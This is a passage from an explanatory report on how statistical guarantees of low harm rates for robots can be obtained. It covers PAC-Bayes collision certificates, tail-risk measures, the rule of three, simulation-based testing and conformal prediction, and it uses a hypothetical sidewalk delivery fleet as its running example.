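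An operator could try to make a small return error guarantee a low rate of harm. The designers would set the penalties so high that any harm event leaves the trip's return below 0.3, and the operator would cancel every trip with a forecast under 0.8. Any harm event on the remaining trips would then create a gap of more than 0.5 between forecast and return, so harm events could occur on at most 4% of all planned trips. That limit is valid but much too high. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would require an average squared error of at most 0.000025, or a typical error of 0.005. One wait for a school class at a crossing could easily lower the return by more than that.

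### Certifying collisions directly

Changing the loss is simpler. If the analyst assigns a loss of 1 to each run with a harm event and 0 to every other run, the average loss is the harm rate, and the PAC-Bayes inequality bounds that rate without any conversion.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, did this for collisions five years before the certificates on return error. They simulated a small ground vehicle driving at a fixed 2.5 m/s through a walled area ten metres wide that contained 20 to 40 upright cylinders. A depth sensor measured distances along 20 rays, and a simple rule steered the vehicle away from nearby obstacles. A run scored 1 if the vehicle hit anything within five seconds, and 0 otherwise.

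Majumdar and colleagues started with 50 versions of the steering rule and searched for the mixture of them with the lowest certified collision rate. The certificate therefore applies to the driving itself, with no return predictor in between. Each data point is a whole run in a newly generated environment, so the data points really are independent. At 99% confidence, the results were:

| Simulated environments | Guaranteed collision-free runs | Estimated true rate |
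|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The guarantees are close to the true rates estimated from 100,000 further environments, and a city councillor could understand what the guarantees mean. The vehicle drives poorly, hitting something in about one run out of eleven, but here that is clear from the certificate.

A guarantee of this kind needs a stated duration. A 30-minute trip contains 360 five-second stretches, so a limit of one collision in 10,000 trips corresponds to roughly one in 3.6 million stretches. A pavement is less crowded than that field of cylinders, and a delivery robot can stop, which the simulated vehicle could not, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The gap between 12% and one in 3.6 million still fairly indicates how much better both the robot and the evidence would have to be.

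The policy with the higher guarantee isn't always the better one, so a buyer who compares certificates could pick the slightly worse policy. Majumdar and colleagues also tuned the steering rule freely instead of choosing among 50 versions. With 100 environments, the freely tuned rule had a guarantee of only 77.6% collision-free runs but achieved about 92.5%, while the mixture of fixed rules had a guarantee of 82.2% and achieved 91.3%. Training needs a loss that improves gradually, so they trained the freely tuned rule on the distance to the nearest obstacle and then computed the certificate for actual collisions. The certified loss can therefore differ from the reward the designers used.

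They tested a 75-gram drone, the Parrot Swing, flying at about 2 m/s among cylinders inside a netted area. From 1,000 simulated environments they computed a guarantee of 88.6% successful flights, and 18 of 20 real flights succeeded. The agreement is encouraging, but twenty flights are too few to confirm the guarantee, because with two failures the true failure rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. The drone also had no sensor for obstacles. A motion-capture system located the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The test therefore left out perception, which Starship blamed for the red-light incident in Tallinn.

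Majumdar and colleagues also derived a version of the guarantee for environments that differ from the test data by a known amount. They trained the simulated vehicle among mostly thin cylinders and computed a guarantee that would also hold among thicker ones. With 5,000 environments, the guarantee was 80.3%, compared with 93.0% if the environments stayed the same. This version requires knowing the size of the change beforehand, which is realistic for the radius of a cylinder.

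None of the obstacles in these experiments was a person, and a collision counted the same at any speed. A yes-or-no collision loss always has this weakness, because it assigns the same value, 1, to a brushed coat sleeve and a broken hip.

### Severity, tails and worst moments

Weighting each outcome by its severity repairs this. An analyst might assign 0.01 to a bruise, 0.1 to a fracture and 1 to a death, and certify the average severity per trip. This requires agreeing on the weights and finding out what happened to the people involved. The average also combines outcomes that most people would want to keep separate. A limit of 0.001 per trip would permit a bruise on every tenth trip or a death on every thousandth, and nobody could tell which from the certificate alone. Measuring severity by the energy of the contact would avoid the argument about weights and express the certificate in joules.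 But it would miss the passengers who fell in the bus, and a pedestrian who breaks a wrist after a gentle push.

Another option is to certify the worst part of the distribution instead of the whole. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at the 1% level is the average cost of the worst 1% of trips, which for this fleet means the worst 20 trips of a day. For a cost X and a share q, the exact definition is

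CVaR_q(X) = the minimum, over all thresholds c, of c + E[max(X − c, 0)]/q

and the c that gives the minimum is the cost that separates the worst trips from the others. Suppose one policy costs 0.01 on every trip, and another costs nothing on 99 trips and 1 on the hundredth. Their averages are equal, but at the 1% level the first has a CVaR of 0.01 and the second has a CVaR of 1.

CVaR also needs a severity scale, and estimating it takes many trips, because a thousand test trips contain only ten from the worst 1%. It can also understate harm that is rarer than the chosen share. Suppose a death counts as 1, and one trip in 10,000 ends in a death while the rest are harmless. The CVaR at 1% is then 0.01, because the worst 1% consists of that trip and 99 harmless ones. An analyst who cares about events that rare has to choose a smaller share, which requires even more trips.

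"Worst" can also refer to a moment within a run. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, certified the average over environments of the worst-case safety in each one. With this score, long careful driving can't make up for one moment of danger, and a late danger counts as much as an early one. This avoids the problem with discounting, but the certified score is still an average over environments.

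Hsu and colleagues give their robot one policy that steers it toward the goal and a backup that takes over when a network's estimate of danger exceeds a threshold. The estimate comes from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method for identifying the situations in which a robot can still avoid failure. This method lets the network learn from near misses as well as collisions, which helps because near misses are far more common. Hsu and colleagues report fewer safety violations than with networks that learned only from yes-or-no labels.

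Hsu and colleagues then used PAC-Bayes Control to compute lower bounds on performance and safety in environments the robot had not seen, which came out between 70% and 90%. They also ran a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces. These tests are closer to real use than a field of cylinders, and the robot relied on its own camera images. But even a 90% bound allows failure in one environment out of ten, and thirty hardware runs can't support a much stronger figure. The bounds also apply to the two policies and the switching rule together, so they would no longer apply if somebody changed the switching threshold.

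### A probability limit during training

All these limits apply to a finished policy. A robot that learns on the street could hurt someone while it is still bad at its job, so some researchers try to keep the probability of a violation low throughout training. Mestres and colleagues state the requirement as a *chance constraint*:

P(the robot stays within its safe set at every step of the run) ≥ 1 − p

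The safe set is a list of acceptable states. A walking Unitree G1 humanoid had to keep the base of its body at least 0.67 metres above the floor and stay within limits on tilt and balance. A small Crazyflie drone had to stay at least 0.1 metres away from obstacles, some of which flew towards it. The allowed probability p of a violation during a ten-second run was 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone.

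At each update, a standard learning algorithm proposes a change to the robot's policy. The method applies the change if it satisfies an estimate of the constraint, and otherwise applies the nearest change that does. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, any violation of the constraint during training stays below a margin, which shrinks with more runs per update and less biased estimates. In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than under the standard algorithm and ended with a comparable reward. In hardware tests, the drone avoided the obstacles, but Mestres and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran.

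The gap between the theorem and the experiments is wide. Learning tended to stall under the pure chance constraint, perhaps because a single yes or no per run gives the algorithm too little to work with. Mestres and colleagues therefore trained on a discounted running cost that charges for each unsafe step. Their appendix gives the exchange rate between the two. For a run of H steps, meeting the limit on the discounted cost guarantees only that the violation probability is at most p × κ, where

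κ = (1 − γᴴ) / (H · (1 − γ) · γᴴ⁻¹)

The humanoid makes 50 decisions a second, so H is 500, and with γ = 0.99 the factor κ is about 30. An allowance of 0.1 then guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 3, or 300%, which is true of any probability. For the drone, with 1,000 steps, κ is about 2,300. The cause is again the discount, which gives almost no weight to a fall in the last second. Mestres and colleagues point out that one can divide the allowance by κ at the start, but this makes the policy much more cautious.

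The theorem also requires far more runs than the experiment used. The required number grows with the number of weights in the network, and the squatting network has at least 160,000. Suppose each component of the estimated gradient lies between −1 and 1, the tolerance is 0.1, and the guarantee should hold with 95% probability over the roughly 6,000 training updates. Then each update needs about 820 million runs. The experiment used 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet this condition and that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

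The training also took place in simulation, where violations hurt nobody. For a delivery robot that trains in a simulator and is deployed with frozen weights, the relevant harm rate is the final policy's. A certificate based on fresh runs of that policy measures this rate more directly than a limit on violations during training does. The training limit becomes valuable once an operator lets robots keep learning among people.

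### What return error is still good for

One practical advantage of return error over every alternative here is that each run provides information about it. If the robot is anywhere near fit for use, a hundred trips will almost certainly include no harm event, so they provide little information about the harm rate, but they do provide a hundred returns and many thousands of states. The invented fleet completes that many trips in 72 minutes. For a company with a new software release and a few prototypes, a certificate for return error may be the only one it can obtain that week.

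A high limit can also be a useful warning. In Tasdighi and colleagues' simulations, every policy from early in training had a higher six-step limit than every fully trained policy for the same robot body. Given one Walker policy of each kind, an engineer could have identified the early one from the certificates alone.

It is less clear what caused the high limits. If they reflected erratic behaviour, they should closely follow the test errors. They do for the fully trained policies, with correlations above 0.9 for almost all the bodies, but the relation is weaker for the early policies, and the correlation for Hopper is only 0.65. The Hopper policy with a test error of 0.004 had one of the highest limits, which was a false alarm judged by that error. A likely cause is that early policies fall sooner, so their runs are shorter and yield fewer data points, which increases the margin. An operator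 would still be right to hold back a robot that keeps falling over, but counting its falls would have been enough to identify it.

A high return error is a reason to investigate a release before deploying it in public, because its developers don't understand something about its trips, but a low error is no reason to deploy it. The robot that bumps into somebody on every trip would also have a low error. Nor does a low error mean that pedestrians will find the robot predictable. The network predicts a sum of points from the robot's internal state, while a pedestrian has to guess from its movements whether it is about to turn left.

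## How many trials does a low harm rate take to show, and can simulation supply them?

A limit on the harm rate has to come from counting the trips that end in harm, and a robot fit for public streets produces very few of those. The easiest record to analyse is one with no harm at all. Suppose each trip ends in harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trips in a row are harmless is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

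(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. For the invented fleet, with its 2,000 trips a day, the rule gives:

| Harm rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Harmless trips needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 100 | 72 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 days |
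| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 41 years |

After a hundred harmless trips, a robot could still have a harm rate as high as 3%, which would mean 60 harm events a day in a fleet that makes 2,000 trips a day. The fleet can show that its rate is below 1 in 10,000 with about two weeks of harmless trips, but that limit still allows 73 harm events a year. A limit of 1 in 10 million allows about one every 14 years, but takes 41 years to show. More robots would shorten the test but not reduce the number of trips it needs. The test also puts people at risk, because a robot whose true rate is at the limit will cause three harm events on average during the test, however low the limit is.

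### Records that include some harm

If k of the n trips ended in harm, the limit is the rate at which k or fewer harm events would have only a 5% chance. This is the p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trips out of n. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published this exact limit in 1934. For low rates it comes to about 4.7/n after one harm event, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five. A single harm event therefore raises the number of trips needed for 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000. For two harm events in 1,000 trips, the exact limit is 0.63%, a little better than the figure of just under 0.8% from the inequality that Tasdighi and colleagues use.

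Better mathematics can't greatly reduce the number of trips needed. Suppose a method certified a rate below 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 harmless trips. A robot with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of completing those trips without harm, so the method would wrongly pass it 37% of the time, while 95% confidence allows at most 5%.

A robot with a true harm rate of 1 in 100,000 trips, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing the test by having at least one harm event in 30,000 trips. Its operator will then be tempted to extend the test until the robot passes. But if the operator extends it to 47,000 trips after one harm event and to 63,000 after two, the chance of passing a robot whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 rises from 5% to about 9%. The operator has to fix the number of trips beforehand or use a statistical method that allows for repeated looks at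 the data.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software, where the usual requirement was a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a flight of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to show a probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. A single copy of such a system would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. A target of 1 in 10 million 30-minute trips is modest by comparison, at about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

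Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Early fixes remove the bugs that cause the most failures, so the remaining ones appear less and less often. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

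Littlewood and Strigini express the limits of a clean record in a way that is easier to grasp than a confidence level. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system with t₀ hours of failure-free running will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so after its fifteen harmless days, the delivery fleet would have even odds of a harm event in the next fifteen. The 95% limit of 1 in 10,000 sounds far more reassuring, but it comes from the same data.

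In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) similarly estimated that showing how often driverless cars injure and kill people would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone can't supply this evidence before release. Fortune (2016) cited 32,028 deaths over about 3 trillion miles of American driving in 2013, or about one per 94 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers, which matches the lower end of the estimated range. If their true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing any improvement would take about 5 billion miles, because the test has to distinguish two nearly equal rates.

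In a RAND statement that Fortune quoted in 2016, Paddock said that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles and that even 10 million would not settle the matter. Waymo's driverless robotaxis had covered over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. In September 2026, Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with just over 1,000 for human drivers. Waymo also reported 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

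With 185 events, sampling error is small, so any serious doubt concerns the comparison with human drivers. Waymo made that comparison itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the direction of the result. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million Waymo miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For injuries, Paddock's remark proved too pessimistic. At the rates Waymo reports, 10 million miles would contain about 7 injury crashes, compared with 38 for human drivers, and chance could hardly explain that gap. For deaths, the remark still holds. At the national rate for 2013, which is only a rough guide to city streets, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record without deaths would barely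 have shown an improvement by the end of June.

This record is the best example of safety evidence for robots among the public, but Waymo could gather it only by putting the cars on the road. On its data page, Waymo calls the record "retrospective validation" and refers readers to other methods for deciding whether a car is ready. Few robot companies could collect anything similar. At no more than 2.7 km a trip, the invented fleet would need about 220 years to cover the same distance. A sidewalk robot also lacks an obvious benchmark, because crash statistics for human drivers don't show how often a courier on foot injures someone.

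### Many trips in few places

Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and their safety record may vary even among these cities. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin. A low average crash rate across several cities does not guarantee a low rate in the next one.

Suppose the delivery company makes 30,000 harmless trips, 3,000 in each of ten neighbourhoods. It has good evidence about those ten. But if the robot were dangerous in a quarter of all neighbourhoods, for instance because it misreads a type of crossing found there, a random choice of ten would miss all the dangerous ones almost 6% of the time. With ten clean records, the company can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that up to 26% of neighbourhoods are dangerous. Another million trips in the same ten would not change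 this figure, because n in the rule of three is here the number of neighbourhoods, which is still ten.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, combine both uncertainties in one guarantee. Their unit is the *task*, which can be a whole environment with its own physics and goals. For the delivery robot it could be a neighbourhood. The tester draws n tasks at random, runs the frozen policy several times in each, and computes a lower limit on its success rate there, using the Clopper–Pearson formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Each of these limits is wrong with probability at most β. The tester then counts the tasks whose limit is below the required success rate. If there are k of them, the share ε of new tasks on which the policy may fall short solves

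P[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K]

Bin(n, q) is the number of successes in n independent trials, each with success probability q. The first term is the chance that at least K of the per-task limits are correct, which accounts for the uncertainty from having few runs. The right-hand side accounts for the uncertainty from having few tasks. The tester may try every K and keep the lowest ε, because the theorem divides the permitted error δ among the n + 1 possible values of K.

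Schnitzer and colleagues used 99% confidence and set β to 0.0001. With those settings, their equation gives the following for a policy that never fails in any test run:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Guaranteed success rate on a task | Share of new tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 91.2% | 80% |
| 100 | 300 | 97.0% | 88% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 93% |

The middle row uses 30,000 runs, as many as the fleet needs for its limit of 1 in 10,000, but its guarantee allows a failure rate of up to 3% in most new places and does not cover one place in eight. More runs per task would raise only the third column. Even if the tester knew the policy's exact success rate on all 200 tasks, the guarantee could cover at most 97.7% of new tasks.

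In the experiments, the policies sometimes failed. Schnitzer and colleagues tested them on a grid with two slippery bridges, on simulated running and walking robots whose mass and size varied, and on a simulated robot that had to visit coloured zones in a prescribed order. They compared the guarantees with estimates from ten million runs per environment. All the guarantees held, and they came closest to the estimates where the policies were most reliable. On the bridges, the guarantees were tighter than those of an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Schnitzer and colleagues call the covered share of tasks "safety", but the term applies to whatever performance the tester chose to measure, which need not involve injury.

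A company that wants only the average harm rate over all places can use the rule of three, provided that every trip comes from a newly drawn place. For the limit of 1 in 10,000, that means 30,000 places with one trip in each. Delivery logs don't meet this condition, because robots return to the same shops and streets. Both guarantees also assume that the tested places are a random sample of the future ones, but companies choose neighbourhoods for their customers and smooth pavements. Schnitzer and colleagues leave cases where this assumption fails to future work.

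### Near misses, prior evidence and multiplication

Near misses are far more common than injuries, but counting them does not by itself lower the upper limit on the harm rate. Suppose the robot brakes within 20 cm of a person on one trip in 200. In 30,000 trips it will do so about 150 times, which is enough to estimate the near-miss rate well. To get a harm rate, the analyst has to multiply that rate by the share of near misses that end in harm. If none of the 150 did, the rule of three limits that share to 3/150, or 2%. The limit on the harm rate is then 1/200 × 2%, or 1 in 10,000, the same as the limit from 30,000 harmless trips without counting near misses.

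The number of near misses cancels out of the calculation. Counting near misses reduces the number of trips needed only if the analyst can take the share that ends in harm from another source, such as an older robot, and assume that it still applies. A new policy that brakes earlier for pedestrians but still misreads traffic lights could make that assumption false. The count would also omit harm that no such near miss precedes, such as the injuries to people inside a bus in Tallinn.

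Prior evidence has a similar weakness. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, a prior belief works like extra harmless trips in the record. To show a harm rate of 1 in 10 million after only 30,000 real trips, an analyst would need a prior belief equivalent to about 29.97 million more trips, so almost the whole guarantee would come from that belief.

A company might cite the success of its earlier software releases to justify this belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n previous products of a method met their target, and nothing else is known about the method, the next one will meet its target with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good releases, that is 90%. The calculation assumes that someone has shown that the first eight releases met the target, and that the ninth is similar to them. Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted measure of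 that similarity.

Engineers can also split a rare event into two more common ones. If the policy steers towards a person on 1 trip in 1,000, and a separate emergency stop fails 1 time in 10,000, multiplying gives a collision on 1 trip in 10 million. A few thousand trips and some tens of thousands of stop tests could support the two figures. But the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and low sun might blind both the policy's camera and the emergency stop's scanner. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. They also note that confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the collision rate directly.

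### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can run day and night without hurting anyone, and testers can focus it on difficult cases. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, did this for two types of robot arm that pick up and place objects. Kim first ran 20,000 simulated trials spread evenly over conditions such as friction, weight and the number of obstacles, then another 10,000 for one type of arm under conditions where it had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The 30,000 trials took less than 14 hours on one workstation, and Kim found four combinations of conditions in which both types usually failed.

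Such a search is good at showing that a robot is unsafe, but it can't produce a harm rate. That arm succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread trials and 63.9% of the concentrated ones, and neither figure predicts its success in a factory, where the conditions occur with different frequencies. Finding no failures is also weak evidence of safety. The simple scripted controller in Kim's study passed all 68 scenarios of a separate test, but even if those scenarios had been a random sample of factory conditions, its true failure rate could be as high as 4.3%.

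*Importance sampling* turns a concentrated search back into a rate. The tester simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the real frequency of a situation x and q(x) its frequency in the simulator, the weight is p(x)/q(x), and the estimated harm rate is

(1/n) · Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · hᵢ

where hᵢ is 1 if run i ended in harm and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a child runs out from between parked cars in front of the robot on one trip in 100,000, that the robot hits the child in a tenth of those cases, and that it causes no other harm. The harm rate is then 1 in a million. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million runs to produce about 100 collisions. If a child runs out in every simulated trip, 1,000 runs are enough, each with a weight of 1/100,000.

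This method needs far fewer trials, but its estimate depends on the assumed frequency of the dangerous situation. If children run out on one trip in 10,000, the harm rate is ten times as high as estimated, and nothing in the simulation would reveal the error. The estimate also leaves out harm from situations that nobody thought of. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers have used importance sampling to assess self-driving cars, but warns that the difficulty of modelling real conditions can bias the guarantees.

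The simulated physics can also be wrong. Kim fine-tuned a robot-control model released by NVIDIA on a standard set of tasks. The model succeeded 97.65% of the time on that benchmark in one simulator and failed all 68 scenarios in another. Kim, who works at the company behind the second test, attributes the drop to the change of simulator. The scenarios seem to have differed too, so the drop probably overstates the effect of the physics alone. The result is still a strong reason not to rely on a score from one simulator.

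### Pairing real trips with simulated ones

Badithela and colleagues measure the simulator's error and correct for it. Their method, SureSim, gives each real trial a simulated twin that reproduces its conditions as closely as possible, and adds many more simulations without a real counterpart. For n pairs and N extra simulations, the estimated success rate is

(average of real − simulated over the n pairs) + (average of all n + N simulated results)

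Suppose the delivery robot completes 90% of 100 real trips and 94% of simulated versions of the same trips, so the simulator overestimates success by 4 points. If the robot succeeds in 93% of all simulated trips, subtracting those 4 points gives an estimated real success rate of 89%. SureSim also computes a confidence interval that is valid however inaccurate the simulator is, provided that the real and simulated cases come from the same distribution.

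The experiments used a robot arm that moved about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Badithela and colleagues generated a 3D model of each from a photograph and took over 2,100 further models from an existing library. They scored each trial between 0 for no grasp and 1 for complete success, and worked with 60 pairs at a time. At 90% confidence:

| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Extra simulations | Real trials saved |
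|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only on tomatoes, tested on other objects | 0.72 | up to 700 | over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 2,100 | over 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | over 2,100 | none |

The correlation between real and simulated scores explains most of the differences. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real scores, so pairing helps only if ρ is above 0.5. More simulation also stops helping beyond a certain point, because the 60 pairs limit how accurately the simulator's error can be estimated. When Badithela and colleagues reused their library to reach 50,000 simulations, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000.

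Even in the best case, a saving of a quarter would only reduce the 41 years to 31. In the experiment with the tomato policy, the interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, which is still 16 percentage points wide. For rare harm, even a saving of a quarter may be optimistic. The real harm rate can't exceed the simulated harm rate plus the share of trips that end in harm in reality but not in simulation. Only real trips can measure that share, and after n pairs without such a mismatch, its upper limit is again 3/n. Ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000 would then take about 30,000 real trips, even with a simulator that has never been wrong.

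### Simulated people

An operator who wants to rely on simulation beyond that point has to argue that the simulator is accurate where nobody has checked it. This can be reasonable for the robot's own body, because engineers can weigh the robot, measure its braking distance on wet paving stones, and compare its camera images with simulated ones, repeating each measurement as often as they like.

Badithela and colleagues placed real and simulated objects in nearly the same position, and the outcomes still sometimes had almost no correlation. Simulated people are much harder to check, and a simulated twin of a delivery trip would need a twin of every pedestrian. If the simulated robot stops ten centimetres further from a woman with a pushchair than the real one did, the simulator has to predict what she would have done, which the recording of the real trip doesn't show.

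Errors in simulating people also directly distort the estimated harm rate. In the example of the child between parked cars, the robot hits a tenth of the simulated children, and that share depends on how fast they run and whether they stop when they see it. If real children freeze in front of the robot more often than simulated ones do, the true share might be a fifth. The harm rate would then be twice the estimate, and more runs with the same simulated children would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

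## Does a guarantee still hold when people react, places change or software is updated?

Recordings of real trips avoid the errors that come from simulating people, but the people in them were reacting to the policy the robot was using at the time. A harm rate therefore depends on both the robot's policy and how people behave around it. When engineers change the policy, people move differently, and if the engineers then adjust the policy to that new behaviour, people change again. The usual theorems don't cover this because they require operating conditions that stay the same whatever the robot does.

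In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving among 20 people in a 12-metre square, using a policy trained among pedestrians who always took the robot into account. When everyone made way, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 99.2% of runs. Their figures imply an average success rate of about 77% in four other crowds, where some or all of the people ignored the robot. Ten failures in 1,250 runs among the yielding people would support a 95% limit of about 1.4% on the failure rate. That limit would be correct for the yielding crowd, but the average failure rate in the other four, about 23%, is roughly 17 times as high.

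Santjoko and colleagues propose a method in which the robot estimates from each person's recent movements whether that person is reacting to it, and relies on cooperation only where the estimates suggest there will be some. A more cautious policy, trained among people who never yield, took paths about 20% longer. The estimates were right 85% of the time in simulation. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, their balanced accuracy was 73%, where guessing would give 50%. In the trials with a physical robot, the researchers themselves labelled who was reacting, so those trials did not test the estimates.

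### What people do around robots in the street

Field studies confirm that people adapt to robots. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of transit spaces, notes that earlier research repeatedly observed bystanders accommodating a robot by clearing a space for it and adjusting to its movements. Passers-by in Tallinn freed delivery robots stuck in the snow. In an experiment with a large sweeping robot and a smaller cleaning robot, size and movement both affected how people walked around them.

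A certificate depends on a record of harmless trips, but a trip may be harmless because the robot drove well or because a pedestrian stepped off the kerb to avoid it. The log looks the same either way, so it is of little help for predicting an encounter with a pedestrian who is looking at a phone and may not move.

Existing studies show that people react to robots, but they show less about how often. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes research on robots in real streets as limited, and much of it as ethnographic observation. Other work uses online surveys and YouTube videos. A certificate would need the frequencies of reactions, measured separately for people who react differently. For example, a toddler may run towards the robot, and a wheelchair user may be unable to leave the pavement to let it pass.

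As people get used to the robot, they may learn to anticipate its turns, or they may stop looking at it. The help in the Tallinn snow came early in the rollout, when the robots were a novelty, so a company would be unwise to count on it in later winters.

### Conformal prediction and why interaction breaks it

Much of the research on this problem uses *conformal prediction*, a method for putting a margin of error around a forecast without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution.

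Suppose the delivery robot forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. An engineer takes 19 encounters and measures how far each pedestrian ended up from the forecast position. In centimetres, from smallest to largest, the errors are

5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 33, 36, 40, 46, 55, 80

To cover the next pedestrian with 90% probability, the engineer takes the 18th smallest error, 55 cm, and programs the robot to stay outside a circle of that radius around the forecast position, with an allowance for the width of both bodies. For n errors and an allowed miss probability α, the radius is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is 19 and α is 0.1, so the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18.

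The new pedestrian's error brings the total to 20, and it is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The pedestrian ends up outside the circle only if this error is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2 in 20. This argument requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are always exchangeable.

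A strict limit needs as much data here as anywhere else. For a miss probability α of 1 in 10,000, the rule requires an error larger than any observed unless the engineer has at least 9,999 encounters. Even then, the stated probability is an average over all the sets of encounters the engineer might have collected. For the limit to hold with confidence 1 − δ for the set actually collected, the number of encounters n must satisfy (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) state this condition for their own method in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*. At 95% confidence, the condition is the rule of three again, which gives 30,000 encounters.

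Once the robot starts using its 55 cm circle, it keeps farther away from people. Suppose they respond by cutting across in front of it, which adds 30 cm to every forecast error. Only 11 of the 19 errors would still be 55 cm or less, so the circle would contain the pedestrian a little over half the time instead of 90%. The engineer can collect new errors and enlarge the circle to 85 cm, but the robot will then change its path again, and people will respond to that change.

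### Simulating the reaction to each plan

In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) try to account for people's reactions to the robot before it moves. The robot first plans a path as if its forecasts were perfect. A simulator then runs several versions of the next few seconds in which the robot follows this plan and the people respond. The forecast errors in those simulations give the radii, and the robot uses them to plan again. The cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.

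The guarantee applies if the cycle has converged, so that the latest plan causes the same behaviour as the one before. For N people and a forecast of T steps, the probability that the robot touches nobody is then at least

1 − α · N · T

In the main experiment, α was 0.05 and the robot looked five steps, or 1.25 seconds, ahead among ten people. The formula gives a lower bound of 1 − (0.05 × 5 × 10), or −150%, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. A 90% guarantee would need an α of 0.002. The experiments instead test a weaker property, that all five forecasts for a given person are within their radii at least 75% of the time.

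That share was 93% in 100 simulated test cases, compared with 85% for an older method that calibrates once on people walking without a robot. Both methods met the 75% target. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 cases with the newer method and 99 with the older one. In this simulator, at least, accounting for interaction improved the forecasts' margins but did not make the robot measurably safer.

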